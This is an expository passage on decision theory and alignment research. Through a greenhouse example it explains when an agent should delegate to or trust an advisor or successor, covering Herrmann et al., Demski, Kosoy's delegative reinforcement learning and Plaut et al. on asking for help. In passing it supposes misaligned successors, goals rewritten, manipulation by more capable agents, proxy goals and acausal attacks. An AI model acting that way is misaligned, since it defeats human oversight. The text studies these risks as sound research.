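The theorem assumes that the expert chooses according to the agent's own payoffs. Suppose the gardener forecasts frost as well as before but doesn't care about the plants and never covers them. Letting her decide then has an expected cost of 0.4 × 10 = 4, twice as much as when the machine decides alone. Perfect forecasts wouldn't change this. If she wanted to run up costs, she would cover the plants only when she expected a mild night. Better forecasts would then raise the expected cost, from 4.76 with her present forecasts to 5.2 with perfect ones.

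Trust in another agent's beliefs is therefore a reason to delegate decisions to it in general only if the two agents share a goal. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove a precise version of this in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They assume that both agents maximize expected utility, that the agent receiving the decision is certain of its own beliefs and goals, and that the range of possible decisions is rich enough. The delegating agent can then value the other's choices in every decision if and only if the two have what they call near-perfect alignment. This means that once the delegating agent learns exactly what the other believes and wants, the other shares every strict preference it has between two actions.

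Letting another agent make a single decision can require much less than a shared goal. Suppose the gardener cares a quarter as much about the plants as the machine does, so she counts frost damage as a loss of 2.5, but she counts covering them as the full loss of 2. After a frost forecast, she expects a loss of 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 if she leaves them uncovered, so she still covers them. She makes the same choices as a gardener who shares the machine's goal, and the machine's expected loss is still 1.24. If covering the plants were a loss of 3, she would never do it. The machine's expected loss would then be 4 if it let her decide, but only 3 if it covered the plants itself.

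The machine can also allow for doubt about her goal. If there is a probability *q* that she doesn't care about the plants at all, letting her decide costs

$$(1-q)\times 1.24+q\times 4$$

This is less than 2 as long as *q* is below about 0.28, so the machine should delegate this decision even if it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that she is indifferent. After a night of neglect, the machine can take back the next decision if she is an advisor, but not if she is a successor that has replaced it.

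Herrmann and colleagues also consider what they call *reach*. A more capable agent has options that the first agent lacks, and it may get into situations the first agent would never face. For example, a contractor might own a heater that keeps out any frost and run it every night because she is paid by the hour. If she charges 1 a night, she is a better choice than the honest gardener at 1.24, even though her goal is different. Reach can also be a disadvantage, because the new options may include sophisticated manipulation and the new situations may have much higher stakes. The first agent then has to compare its own performance on the problems it would meet with the other agent's performance on a different set of problems. Even an agent that deserves trust in every decision may be a bad choice if it brings about worse problems.

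This seems the right way to think about delegating particular decisions, but the result depends on how accurate the estimates are. The contractor looks safe because the example specifies everything she can do. To judge a much more capable agent, the machine would have to assign probabilities to options it hasn't thought of.

### Trust in a later self

An agent can also totally trust its own later self. In the formula, 𝔼(*X*) is then the agent's later estimate. If the machine will only gather more evidence and knows that it will process it correctly, it satisfies the reflection principle, which implies total trust. It should therefore be willing to wait for the evening forecast before deciding about the covers. If it expects a fault to distort its later estimates, as Ulysses expected the Sirens to distort his judgment, total trust fails and it should decide now.

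The requirement of a shared goal also applies when a machine lets its later self decide. Even if the machine is right to expect its later self to predict frost perfectly, those predictions won't protect the tomatoes if a rewrite has replaced the machine's goal by then.

A logical inductor's self-trust has the same one-sided form as total trust but holds only approximately. The theorem from Dorst and colleagues doesn't show that this approximate trust justifies delegating, because it assumes that both agents' probabilities obey the laws of probability exactly. An agent that is still working out the consequences of its beliefs can't guarantee that.

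### Demski's research on bounded agents

Abram Demski has been looking for conditions under which agents with limited computing power should trust each other. The 2024 project description *Seeking Collaborators* treats trust as the main obstacle to tiling results. An agent that trusts its own future decisions has no reason to restrict them in advance.

Demski wants such results to apply to people and machines as well. The results might show when people can justifiably trust an AI, or when an AI would leave human decisions alone. Demski knew of no one else still working on tiling.

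So far, the work consists of definitions, simplified models and the limited tiling result for logical induction. Its assumptions have changed, as Demski (2026) explains in *Understanding Trust: Project Update*. *Understanding Trust* treated self-modifying actions as a separate class, with known effects that never fail. A follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, assumes instead that every action may disrupt the agent's computation, with a probability the agent has to estimate. Demski calls this an incremental improvement. It is useful for a machine in a real greenhouse, where a leaking pipe can damage the computer, and it relaxes the assumption of perfect self-knowledge in the model from Everitt and colleagues.

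Demski's earlier work focused on *updateless* decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it made its observations. In a description of a research stream for the MATS fellowship programme, Demski gives this lower priority and turns to agents that act on their current beliefs, which should be somewhat closer to what happens in leading AI companies. The proposed model has two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI. The question is when the first should trust the second. In another description of the stream, Demski starts with the simpler but already difficult case of an agent that trusts itself.

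An answer for two inductors would mainly concern beliefs. To cover goals as well, Demski wants to extend the theory to machines that serve people who are unsure of their own values, since standard models of value learning assume that people know what they want. Other planned extensions would cover several people who disagree, and cases where people and machines describe the world in different terms. In 2024, Demski called the ideas for this last case "murky and speculative". The 2026 update is more hopeful, mostly because of *Condensation*, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat that might allow definitions of agency and alignment that still hold when the world-model changes.

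## Learning a goal by handing choices to an advisor

When frost threatened, the greenhouse machine knew how much it would lose from frost and from using covers, so it could work out whether to let the gardener decide. A machine still learning its goal doesn't have those figures. It may not know what counts as a good harvest, or which of its actions would ruin one. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes a machine that learns both by occasionally letting an advisor choose an action and watching what the advisor does. Kosoy proves that if the advisor chooses well enough, a very patient machine does almost as well as one that knew everything from the start.

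### The setting

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring someone's goals from their actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats this as a game between a human and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, which the robot doesn't know at first. Kosoy's setting is a special case in which the human helps only by acting when the robot asks. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, credits the idea of asking to Clouse, who called it "ask for help" in 1997.

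At each step, the machine either takes an ordinary action or delegates. If it delegates, the advisor picks an ordinary action, which has the same effect as if the machine had taken it. The machine sees which action the advisor picked and its own next sensor readings, but it never sees the reward. The advisor knows both the environment and the reward, and can't hand the choice back.

The reward function *r* gives every history a score between 0 and 1. Kosoy replaces the discount factor with a *horizon* *t*, so that a reward *n* steps ahead has a weight of *e*^(−*n*/*t*). A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps. With *h*ₙ for the history at step *n*, the utility is

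$$U_t=\frac{\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}e^{-n/t}\,r(h_n)}{\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}e^{-n/t}}$$

Dividing by the sum of the weights turns the total into an average. If a greenhouse yields a reward of 0.8 at every step, its utility is 0.8 at any horizon. A single step's reward contributes at most about 1/*t*.

### What it means to learn

Each hypothesis in this model consists of an environment, a reward function and a policy for the advisor. The machine starts with a list of hypotheses and doesn't know which one is true.

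Kosoy lets the machine's policy depend on the horizon. One can picture a series of machines, each built for a longer horizon than the last and each with its own policy π*ₜ*. The series *learns* a list of hypotheses if, for every hypothesis υ on the list,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big(\mathrm{EU}^{*}_{\upsilon}(t)-\mathrm{EU}^{\pi_t}_{\upsilon}(t)\big)=0$$

EU\* is the best expected utility that any policy could achieve if υ is true, and the other term is the expected utility the machine achieves. The difference is the machine's *regret*, the utility it loses compared with an agent that knew the truth from the start. A list is *learnable* if some series of policies learns it. Many short lists are not learnable without an advisor because of traps.

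Kosoy also shows that if a list is learnable, any machine that maximizes expected utility will learn it, as long as its prior gives every hypothesis on the list a positive probability. Designers therefore don't need to find the particular policies that learn the list. To see why, suppose that some policy has a regret of 0.001, averaged over the prior. The maximizing machine does at least as well on average, so its average regret is at most 0.001 too. Regret is never negative, so the machine's regret under a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.01 is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. As the horizon grows, the average regret goes to zero, and so does the regret under each hypothesis.

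### How rational the advisor has to be

The advisor may make mistakes, but costly mistakes must be rare. Let *L*(*h*, *a*) be the loss from taking action *a* after history *h*, which is the difference between the best attainable value and the value of taking *a* and acting optimally afterwards. An advisor with policy α is *β-rational* if, for every history and action,

$$\alpha(a\mid h)\;\le\; e^{-\beta L(h,a)}\,\max_{b}\,\alpha(b\mid h)$$

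Under this condition, an action that loses *L* may be at most *e*^(−β*L*) times as likely as the advisor's most likely action. A larger β means a more careful advisor. The condition also implies that the most likely action is optimal, because if it had a positive loss, it would have to be less likely than itself.

A *soft maximizer*, an agent that chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability, satisfies a condition of this kind. For example, take a horizon of 1,000,000 steps and β = 100,000:

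| What the action costs | Loss *L* | Highest allowed likelihood, relative to the most likely action |
|---|---|---|
| The reward from one step | 0.000001 | 0.90 |
| The reward from 10 steps | 0.00001 | 0.37 |
| The reward from 100 steps | 0.0001 | 0.000045 |
| Half of all attainable reward | 0.5 | *e*^(−50,000) |

The gardener can waste individual steps nearly as often as she uses them well, but she must almost never do anything that ruins the crop.

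### The theorem and the algorithm

The theorem applies to any countable list of hypotheses, which may be infinite as long as one can number its entries. Suppose that under every hypothesis, the advisor is β-rational, and that β grows faster than *t*^(2/3) as the horizon gets longer. Then the list is learnable. (The full theorem also allows the advisor to become corrupted, under conditions that keep this avoidable.)

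For a finite list of *N* hypotheses, Kosoy proves this by constructing a policy. The machine starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 1/*N*. At each step, it does the following:

1. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' theorem on everything it has seen, including any action the advisor has picked.
2. It discards every hypothesis whose probability is *t*^(−1/3) or less, and rescales the others so that they add up to 1.
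3. It calculates the expected loss of each action, averaged over the remaining hypotheses.
4. If the smallest expected loss is below a threshold ε, it takes that action itself. Otherwise, it delegates.

The threshold is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{\beta\,t^{1/3}}$$

With the figures from the table, the machine discards hypotheses when their probability falls to 0.01, and ε is 0.0000001, a tenth of the value of one step. The machine therefore acts alone only when it expects to lose very little. For an infinite list of hypotheses, Kosoy lets machines with longer horizons consider more of them.

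To calculate the losses, the agent needs the exact value of every action under every hypothesis. In a complicated environment, this takes far more computation than any real machine could do, so the result is about what an agent can learn from the available information.

### Why every delegation is informative

Kosoy shows that a machine that delegates whenever it is unsure will not go on asking forever, because it can expect to learn something each time it asks.

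Whenever the machine delegates, the advisor's choice probabilities differ between the remaining hypotheses, so the choice is evidence about which hypothesis is true. If the probabilities were the same under every hypothesis, the advisor's most likely action would be the same too. A β-rational advisor's most likely action is optimal, so that action would be optimal under every hypothesis and its expected loss would be zero. This is below the threshold, so the machine would have taken the action without asking.

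The proof also gives a minimum for how much the machine learns. For each hypothesis, rescale the advisor's probabilities so that the most likely action gets 1. An action with loss *L* then gets at most *e*^(−β*L*). When the machine delegates, every action has an expected loss of at least ε, and it follows that each action's rescaled probability, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac1e\right)\beta\varepsilon\;=\;1-0.63\,t^{-1/3}$$

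If all the hypotheses agreed, some action would have an average of exactly 1, so the gap measures how much they disagree. The expected information from seeing the choice is at least proportional to the square of this gap, and hence to *t*^(−2/3).

This argument doesn't work for very improbable hypotheses, which is why the machine discards them. Suppose a hypothesis with a probability of 1 in 100,000 implies that watering the plants would destroy everything. It adds 0.00001 to the expected loss of watering, a hundred times the threshold, so the machine would ask the gardener. But it would almost certainly see her water the plants, as it expected, and would learn very little. Discarding such hypotheses is risky because one of them may be true. The probability that the machine ever discards the true hypothesis is at most (*N* − 1)*t*^(−1/3). With six hypotheses and a horizon of 1,000,000, this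 bound is 5%.

The machine's uncertainty, measured as entropy, starts at ln *N* and can't fall below zero. If each delegation is expected to reduce this entropy by an amount proportional to *t*^(−2/3), the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to *t*^(2/3).

### Where the exponent comes from

A reader of Kosoy's essay explains the two-thirds as a compromise between two kinds of loss. Suppose the threshold were *t*^(−1/*x*)/β, where the designers can choose *x*.

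The machine acts alone on most steps and may lose up to the threshold each time. Only about the first *t* steps matter much, because of discounting, so the total loss from acting alone is about

$$t\cdot\frac{t^{-1/x}}{\beta}=\frac{t^{(x-1)/x}}{\beta}$$

Delegating also has a cost, because the advisor isn't perfect. An action with loss *L* has a probability of at most *e*^(−β*L*), so it contributes at most *Le*^(−β*L*) to the advisor's expected loss. This is largest when *L* = 1/β, where it equals 1/(*e*β). Each delegation therefore loses an amount on the order of 1/β, even counting the risk of traps. The information from each delegation is proportional to *t*^(−2/*x*), which allows about *t*^(2/*x*) delegations. Their total loss is about

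$$\frac{t^{2/x}}{\beta}$$

A stricter threshold reduces the loss from acting alone but leads to more delegations. The best compromise makes the two exponents equal, so (*x* − 1)/*x* = 2/*x*, which gives *x* = 3. For a horizon of 1,000,000 and leaving out constant factors:

| *x* | Threshold | Loss from acting alone | Delegations | Loss from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/(1,000β) | 1,000/β | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000/β |
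| 3 | 1/(100β) | 10,000/β | 10,000 | 10,000/β |
| 4 | 1/(32β) | 32,000/β | 1,000 | 1,000/β |

With *x* = 3, both losses are about *t*^(2/3)/β, so they vanish at long horizons only if β grows faster than *t*^(2/3). Adding the risk of discarding the truth gives Kosoy's bound on the regret, averaged over the *N* hypotheses:

$$\text{average regret}\;\le\; C\,\frac{t^{2/3}}{\beta}+\frac{N-1}{t^{1/3}}$$

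*C* depends on the number of actions and hypotheses, and barely on *t*.

The requirement on β is easier to meet when all mistakes are small. Suppose the reward depends only on the latest action and the sensor reading that follows it, and the advisor softly maximizes the next reward with a fixed level of carefulness. A given mistake then causes a loss proportional to 1/*t*, so the same behaviour corresponds to a β that grows in proportion to *t*, which more than meets the requirement. Both terms of the bound then shrink like *t*^(−1/3), so the total reward lost over the horizon grows only like *t*^(2/3).

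The number of delegations grows with the horizon, but their share of the steps falls. Leaving out constants again, the machine delegates 10,000 times in a million steps (1%) and a million times in a billion steps (0.1%).

### Three canisters

Kosoy illustrates the method with an environment that has three actions. One earns a reward of 1, one earns nothing, and one leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. Each way of assigning these results to the actions is a hypothesis, so there are six hypotheses.

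In the greenhouse, each action could be opening one of three unlabelled canisters. One releases plant food, one is empty, and one holds weedkiller. The machine can't tell by looking which is which. If the horizon is again 1,000,000 and the gardener, acting as advisor, is only just careful enough for β = 100,000, she opens the plant food 52.5% of the time, the empty canister 47.5% of the time, and the weedkiller with probability below *e*^(−100,000).

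The machine can't safely choose for itself, so it delegates. Suppose the gardener opens canister A, and when the machine delegates again, she opens B:

| Canister A | Canister B | Canister C | Probability at first | After she opens A | After she also opens B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant food | Empty | Weedkiller | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Plant food | Weedkiller | Empty | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Empty | Plant food | Weedkiller | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
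| Empty | Weedkiller | Plant food | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Weedkiller | Plant food | Empty | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Weedkiller | Empty | Plant food | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

The machine needs only two of the gardener's choices to identify the weedkiller, because she would never open it. Finding the plant food takes longer, because she opens the empty canister nearly as often as the plant food. The zeros stand for probabilities so small that the machine discards those hypotheses.

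Choosing the empty canister wastes one step, which costs 1/*t*. If the machine has a remaining doubt *p* about which canister is better, the expected loss of its favourite is *p*/*t*. It stops delegating when this falls below the threshold, which happens when

$$p<\frac{t^{2/3}}{\beta}$$

Here the limit is 0.1, so the machine starts acting alone once it is 90% sure. It reaches that point when the gardener has opened one canister 22 more times than the other, which takes about 350 delegations on average. The machine then opens that canister every time.

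There is a 10% chance that the machine has picked the empty one, so its expected utility is about 0.9. It will never find out whether it chose wrongly, because it doesn't see the reward and no longer has a reason to ask. The formula also shows that β has to grow faster than *t*^(2/3) for the allowed doubt to shrink to zero as the horizon grows. With β = 1,000,000, the gardener opens the plant food 73% of the time, and the machine needs only about 11 delegations to reduce the risk of a wrong choice to less than 1%.

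The example also explains why the machine doesn't delegate every time, a question raised in the discussion of the essay. If it did, it would get only the gardener's utility of about 0.52. It does better by working out which canister she prefers and then opening that one consistently. Designers could also penalize the machine for each delegation, and Kosoy says this would need only a straightforward adjustment to the proof.

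The general bounds are much looser than these figures. For three actions and six hypotheses, Kosoy's proof limits the expected number of delegations to about 323*t*^(2/3), which is more than the horizon until *t* reaches about 34 million. Even if β equals *t*, the bound on the average regret doesn't fall below 0.1 until the horizon is nearly 50 billion steps. The theorem shows that the regret eventually disappears, but it guarantees very little for a machine that has to run a greenhouse for a few seasons.

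### How choices can identify the goal

The reward function is part of each hypothesis, so the learning process is uninfluenceable, in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, as long as the hypotheses describe the gardener's behaviour correctly. The machine therefore can't gain by steering its estimate towards an easier goal.

Delegation can also distinguish between two goals that fit ordinary training examples equally well. Suppose the machine has two hypotheses about the gardener, that she wants thriving plants or that she wants pictures of ripe tomatoes. The same actions serve both goals until someone considers hanging a photograph in front of the camera. If the difference matters enough, the machine delegates the choice to her. If she wanted pictures, she would most likely hang up the photograph, so each time she waters the plants instead, the hypothesis about pictures becomes less probable.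 If the difference never matters enough for the machine to delegate, confusing the two goals does little harm.

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the method may also help against *acausal attacks*. In such an attack, a hostile intelligence elsewhere simulates the machine's surroundings so closely that the machine can't tell whether it is in the simulation, and arranges for harmful actions to have good results there. If the machine delegates when the simulation and the real world call for different actions, it can see that the gardener doesn't behave as she would in the simulation. Kosoy claims only that this works to some extent. The theorem holds for any prior that gives every hypothesis some probability, but a prior that favours hostile hypotheses could make learning much slower. Kosoy leaves open how much damage this could do.

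The theorem assumes that the advisor already knows what to do, in the sense that the advisor's most likely action is the optimal one. Kosoy (2017) calls this assumption "rather strong" in a follow-up from the same year, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, and studies a weaker requirement. Suppose the best treatment for a blight is a complicated sequence of valve settings that the gardener would never think of. Her most likely action is then not optimal, and the theorem doesn't apply. The machine can outperform her by avoiding her random mistakes, as it does with the canisters, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can learn to pursue her goal in ways that are beyond her. This is a serious limitation for a method of teaching goals to machines meant to be more capable than their teachers.

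### An advisor who sometimes enters traps

Tom Everitt, the lead author of the theorems about realistic agents, raised an objection in the discussion of the essay. A soft maximizer takes every action with some positive probability, including the ones that lead to traps. How, then, can a machine be safe if it relies on one? A longer version of the objection runs as follows:

1. The machine avoids traps mainly by delegating to a soft maximizer.
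2. A soft maximizer takes any action with a finite loss with positive probability.
3. Actions that lead to traps have a finite loss.
4. So the machine falls into traps with positive probability.
5. A machine that does so loses an amount of reward proportional to the time it runs.
6. So the machine can't be guaranteed to attain most of the value.

Kosoy replies that step 5 is true only of a fixed policy. If a fixed policy enters a trap with probability *p*, it loses about *pt* over *t* steps, a constant share of the total. But in this model, both the machine and the advisor use a different policy for each horizon. The probability *p*(*t*) goes to zero as *t* grows, so the loss, *p*(*t*) × *t*, is a shrinking share of the total. In the canister example, the probability that the gardener opens the weedkiller when asked falls faster than *e*^(−*t*^(2/3)), while the number of times the machine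 asks grows only like *t*^(2/3).

The machine can sometimes act without asking the advisor, even though there is always some chance that an action leads to disaster. Utility lies between 0 and 1, so a disaster can lower utility by at most 1, and the machine can accept a sufficiently small risk of it. If a disaster were infinitely bad, the machine would always be better off asking.

The reply to Everitt is mathematically correct, but it makes the guarantee depend on an advisor who becomes more careful as the stakes rise. People do this up to a point, but they still get tired and misread labels. Suppose the gardener opens the weedkiller by accident once in every million choices, whatever the horizon. Since ln(1,000,000) is about 14, her β is at most about 14, which is less than *t*^(2/3) once the horizon is longer than about 50 steps. She could still be a useful advisor for a while. If the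 machine asked her 10,000 times over a horizon of 1,000,000 steps, the chance of an accident would be only about 1%. Over a billion steps, with 1,000,000 delegations, it would be 63%.

### An advisor who has only beliefs

The theorem also assumes, in effect, that the advisor knows the true environment. Kosoy considers this assumption unrealistic but doesn't think one can simply drop it. If an action is a trap in one environment and necessary for success in another, and nothing distinguishes the two beforehand, no machine can be sure of doing well in both. What the people involved know in advance therefore limits any guarantee, but a designer can still reasonably expect the machine to do at least as well as the designer's own knowledge allows.

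A corollary of the theorem shows how the machine can acquire that knowledge without anyone writing it down. The advisor now has a belief ξ, which assigns probabilities to environments, and is β-rational for the average environment that this belief describes. The machine knows neither the belief nor the reward function. Its prior covers various possibilities for both, and satisfies

$$P(\text{environment }k\mid \text{the advisor's belief is }\xi)=\xi(k)$$

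This is van Fraassen's reflection principle applied to the advisor. Under this condition, a machine that maximizes expected utility satisfies

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\Big(\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{k\sim\xi}\big[\mathrm{EU}^{\pi}_{k}(t)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{k\sim\xi}\big[\mathrm{EU}^{\pi_t}_{k}(t)\big]\Big)=0$$

Both terms average over environments according to the *advisor's* belief. As the horizon grows, the machine therefore does as well as any policy could, judged by that belief.

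For example, the gardener might be 90% sure that a blue canister holds a fertilizer that would permanently raise the yield from 0.8 to 1, and think there is a 10% chance that it holds weedkiller. Opening it has an expected value of 0.9, which is more than 0.8, so she favours doing so. A machine that knew nothing about the canister could infer from her choices that it is worth opening, and opening it is the best policy by her beliefs. The corollary would still be true if the canister held weedkiller and the crop were lost.

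The machine also inherits her errors. The condition on its prior requires it to trust her beliefs completely, which rules out a machine that has noticed she tends to be overconfident and tries to correct for it.

The guarantee is stronger if the environments she considers possible, together with her reward function, form a learnable list. A second corollary shows that the machine's regret then goes to zero in each of those environments, not just on average. Suppose she doesn't know whether the tomatoes grow better when watered at noon or at dusk, and a few days of either would do no lasting harm. The machine can try both and will end up watering at the better time, even if she would have guessed wrong.

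## Advisors who only avoid disaster

A machine must press one of two buttons, and it can press only once. One button leads to heaven, where the machine receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The other leads to hell, where it receives nothing forever. The machine can't tell which is which before pressing. If it presses the left button with probability *p*, its expected loss is a fraction 1 − *p* of the attainable reward when heaven is on the left, and *p* when heaven is on the right. One of these fractions is always at least half. More time doesn't help, because the machine learns which button leads to heaven only by pressing one.

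Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and describe how learning theorists usually avoid it. Some assume that good performance later can make up for any mistake, or that someone resets the machine after each attempt. Others measure regret only from the state the machine has already reached. By that measure, a machine in hell has zero regret, because no action there is better than any other. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to do well by such standards in a wide range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

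The machine therefore has to learn about the buttons from outside. If people can already do a task, someone has the necessary knowledge, but much of it may be intuitive and hard to write down. An advisor can pass it on by acting, and she may not need to know much.

### A merely sane advisor

Kosoy's earlier theorem required the advisor's most likely action to be optimal. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* and the paper that followed in 2019 require much less of the advisor but, unlike the earlier theorem, assume that the machine can see its reward.

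The world is a finite *Markov decision process*. It has a finite list of states, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action, possibly with some randomness. Write *V*⁰(*s*) for the best value attainable from state *s* in the limit of unlimited patience, and *Q*⁰(*s*, *a*) for the best value still attainable after taking action *a* there. An advisor is *ε-sane* if, in every state,

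- she takes only actions with *Q*⁰(*s*, *a*) = *V*⁰(*s*), so she never destroys long-term value;
- there is some action, optimal for any sufficiently patient agent, that she takes with a probability above ε.

Wasting a day in the greenhouse doesn't change the long-run value, so a sane gardener can waste as many days as she likes. If no vent setting does lasting harm, she can even choose settings at random. A machine that always delegated to her could do badly, so the theorem has to show that a machine can outperform her.

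As before, the machine starts with *N* hypotheses about the world and the advisor, one of them true, but they now all share the same reward function. Kosoy's algorithm is a version of *posterior sampling*, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true:

1. At the start of each episode of *T* steps, the machine draws a hypothesis and plans to act optimally under it.
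2. Before each step, it checks the planned action against every hypothesis it still holds. If the advisor might take that action under all of them, the action is safe and the machine takes it. Otherwise, it delegates.
3. It updates its probabilities on the new state and on any action the advisor has taken.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the machine discards the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the episode taking actions that are safe under all the remaining hypotheses. When no such action exists, it delegates to the advisor.

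The example of the three unlabelled canisters shows how much it helps the machine to see its reward. Suppose the gardener opens the plant food 52.5% of the time and the empty canister 47.5% of the time, as before, but now never opens the weedkiller. The machine delegates, and she opens canister A. If the reward is 1, A holds the plant food, and the machine can open it itself from then on. If the reward is 0, A is empty, and the machine delegates until she opens a different canister, which must be the plant food. This takes about two delegations on average, compared with about 350 for the machine that couldn't see its reward.

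### The bound and its price

As in the earlier proof, the number of delegations is limited because the machine can expect to learn something from each one. The hypothesis it is following implies that the advisor takes the planned action with probability above ε, while at least one other hypothesis implies that she never does. Both hypotheses have probability at least η, so the expected information from each delegation is at least proportional to ηε, and the expected number of delegations is at most about ln *N*/(ηε).

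Write *t* for the horizon 1/(1 − γ), |*A*| for the number of actions, and τ for a measure of how many steps' worth of reward a recoverable mistake can cost. The regret, averaged over the hypotheses and scaled so that losing everything counts as 1, is then at most

$$C\left(\eta N+\frac{\tau}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{\eta\,t}}+\frac{T\ln N}{\eta^{2}\,t}\Big(\frac1\varepsilon+|A|\Big)\right)$$

From left to right, the terms cover the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, the recoverable damage left at the end of each episode, the reward lost by following wrong hypotheses, and the loss from delegating. *C* is a constant that Kosoy doesn't calculate. If η shrinks like *t*^(−1/4) and *T* grows like *t*^(1/4), all four terms shrink like *t*^(−1/4).

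The total reward lost over the horizon then grows like *t*^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows only like *t*^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a machine with a horizon of a million steps would lose about 32,000 steps' worth of reward and delegate about 32 times. The machine that never sees its reward would lose about 10,000 steps' worth and delegate about 10,000 times.

The constants matter, however. With six hypotheses, three actions, ε = 0.1 and τ = 1, which fits the canisters, the bound for each separate hypothesis stays above 1, and so guarantees nothing, until the horizon exceeds two million steps. This is true even if *C* is only 1.

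Everitt's objection about advisors who sometimes enter traps doesn't arise here only because the definition of sanity excludes them. The gardener who opens the weedkiller by accident once in a million choices isn't sane by this definition, however useful she is. Kosoy calls the requirement unrealistic for humans and notes that it rules out the intended use, in which an AI prevents catastrophes that people can't prevent themselves. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2019), a later variant covers some catastrophes beyond the advisor's abilities. The announcement also mentions that protection from traps extends to harmful self-modification.

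### Worlds with infinitely many states

The theorem assumes finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. The designers also have to fix the horizon in advance, because η and *T* depend on it. They could perhaps relax some of these conditions, but sanity isn't enough in every possible environment. Kosoy proved this in November 2017, in *Why DRL doesn’t work for arbitrary environments*, with a counterexample that has two hypotheses. In that example, once the agent has taken a certain action, it is too late to do anything.

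A feeding tank in the greenhouse can illustrate how this happens. Each day the machine either adds a scoop from bin A or bin B or opens the tank, which it can do only once. One bin holds nutrients and the other a substance that neutralizes them, but nothing shows which is which until the tank is open. The greenhouse earns nothing before then. Afterwards it earns 1 − 1/(1 + *s*) a day forever, where *s* is the number of good scoops minus the number of bad ones. If the bad scoops outnumber the good, it earns nothing.

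A sane gardener with unlimited patience never opens the tank, because it is always worth adding one more good scoop first. She may draw from both bins equally often, since a later good scoop can cancel any bad one, so the machine learns nothing about the bins from her choices. But the machine has a finite horizon and must open the tank at some point, and a mixture that succeeds in one world fails in the other. It therefore faces the two buttons again, even with a sane advisor.

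This can't happen in a finite world, because the surplus *s* can take only finitely many values. Kosoy suggests ruling out advisors who cause small losses far in the future, though that requirement might be too strict. Another option is to let hypotheses describe only part of the world and treat the rest as an opponent who may do anything.

### A mentor and a measure of similarity

The designers of a real greenhouse would find it hard to supply a finite list of complete hypotheses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) instead assumes that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

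In the model, a situation is a point *x* in *n*-dimensional space, with dimensions such as temperature and humidity. The machine either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows what she would do. The payoff μ(*x*, *y*) is the probability that action *y* avoids catastrophe at that step. The machine never sees payoffs, because in real life we can see whether a disaster has happened but not how likely it was.

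The chance of avoiding catastrophe over all steps is the product of the payoffs at each step. Regret here is the mentor's product minus the machine's, and it has to approach zero as the number of steps *T* grows. A small average risk isn't enough, because a machine that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

The assumption about similar situations is called *local generalization*. If π is the mentor's policy, there must be a constant *L* such that, for any two situations *x* and *x*′,

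$$\big|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The left side is the difference in safety between what the mentor would do now and what she did in the other situation. The machine doesn't need to know *L*, or even how to represent situations as points, as long as it can measure how far the present situation is from the nearest relevant situation in which it asked the mentor.

Much of the difficulty lies in choosing this measure of distance. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps once a spot exceeds 3 mm, the measure has to place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The mentor's choice must also depend only on what the machine can observe. If the gardener can smell weedkiller and the machine can't, two situations that look identical to the machine may call for different actions.

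### Why similarity isn't enough

Even with local generalization, a machine that asks its advisor on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof represents situations as numbers from 0 to 1 and divides that range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest in the middle and zero at the edges. Asking in one section reveals nothing about which action is safe in the others.

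For example, with a million steps, 10,000 sections, at most 1,000 questions and *L* = 1, the machine has no answer for at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together these risks reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

The number of sections must be well above the number of questions but well below the number of steps. With a million sections, each error would do so little harm that the machine would keep at least a 61% chance.

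This construction works only if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, by either of two standard measures. A finite *VC dimension* limits the number of situations for which the class allows every combination of answers. This is enough if the situations are sufficiently random. A finite *Littlestone dimension* limits how many mistakes an opponent can force on a learner by choosing the situations one at a time, and is enough even with such an opponent. The class of rules "open the vents above temperature T", where T can be any temperature, has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension.

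The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with her. This keeps the number of mistakes small. It also asks before taking any action the mentor has never taken in a sufficiently similar situation, which limits the harm from each mistake. Both the regret and the share of steps on which the algorithm asks approach zero.

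### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

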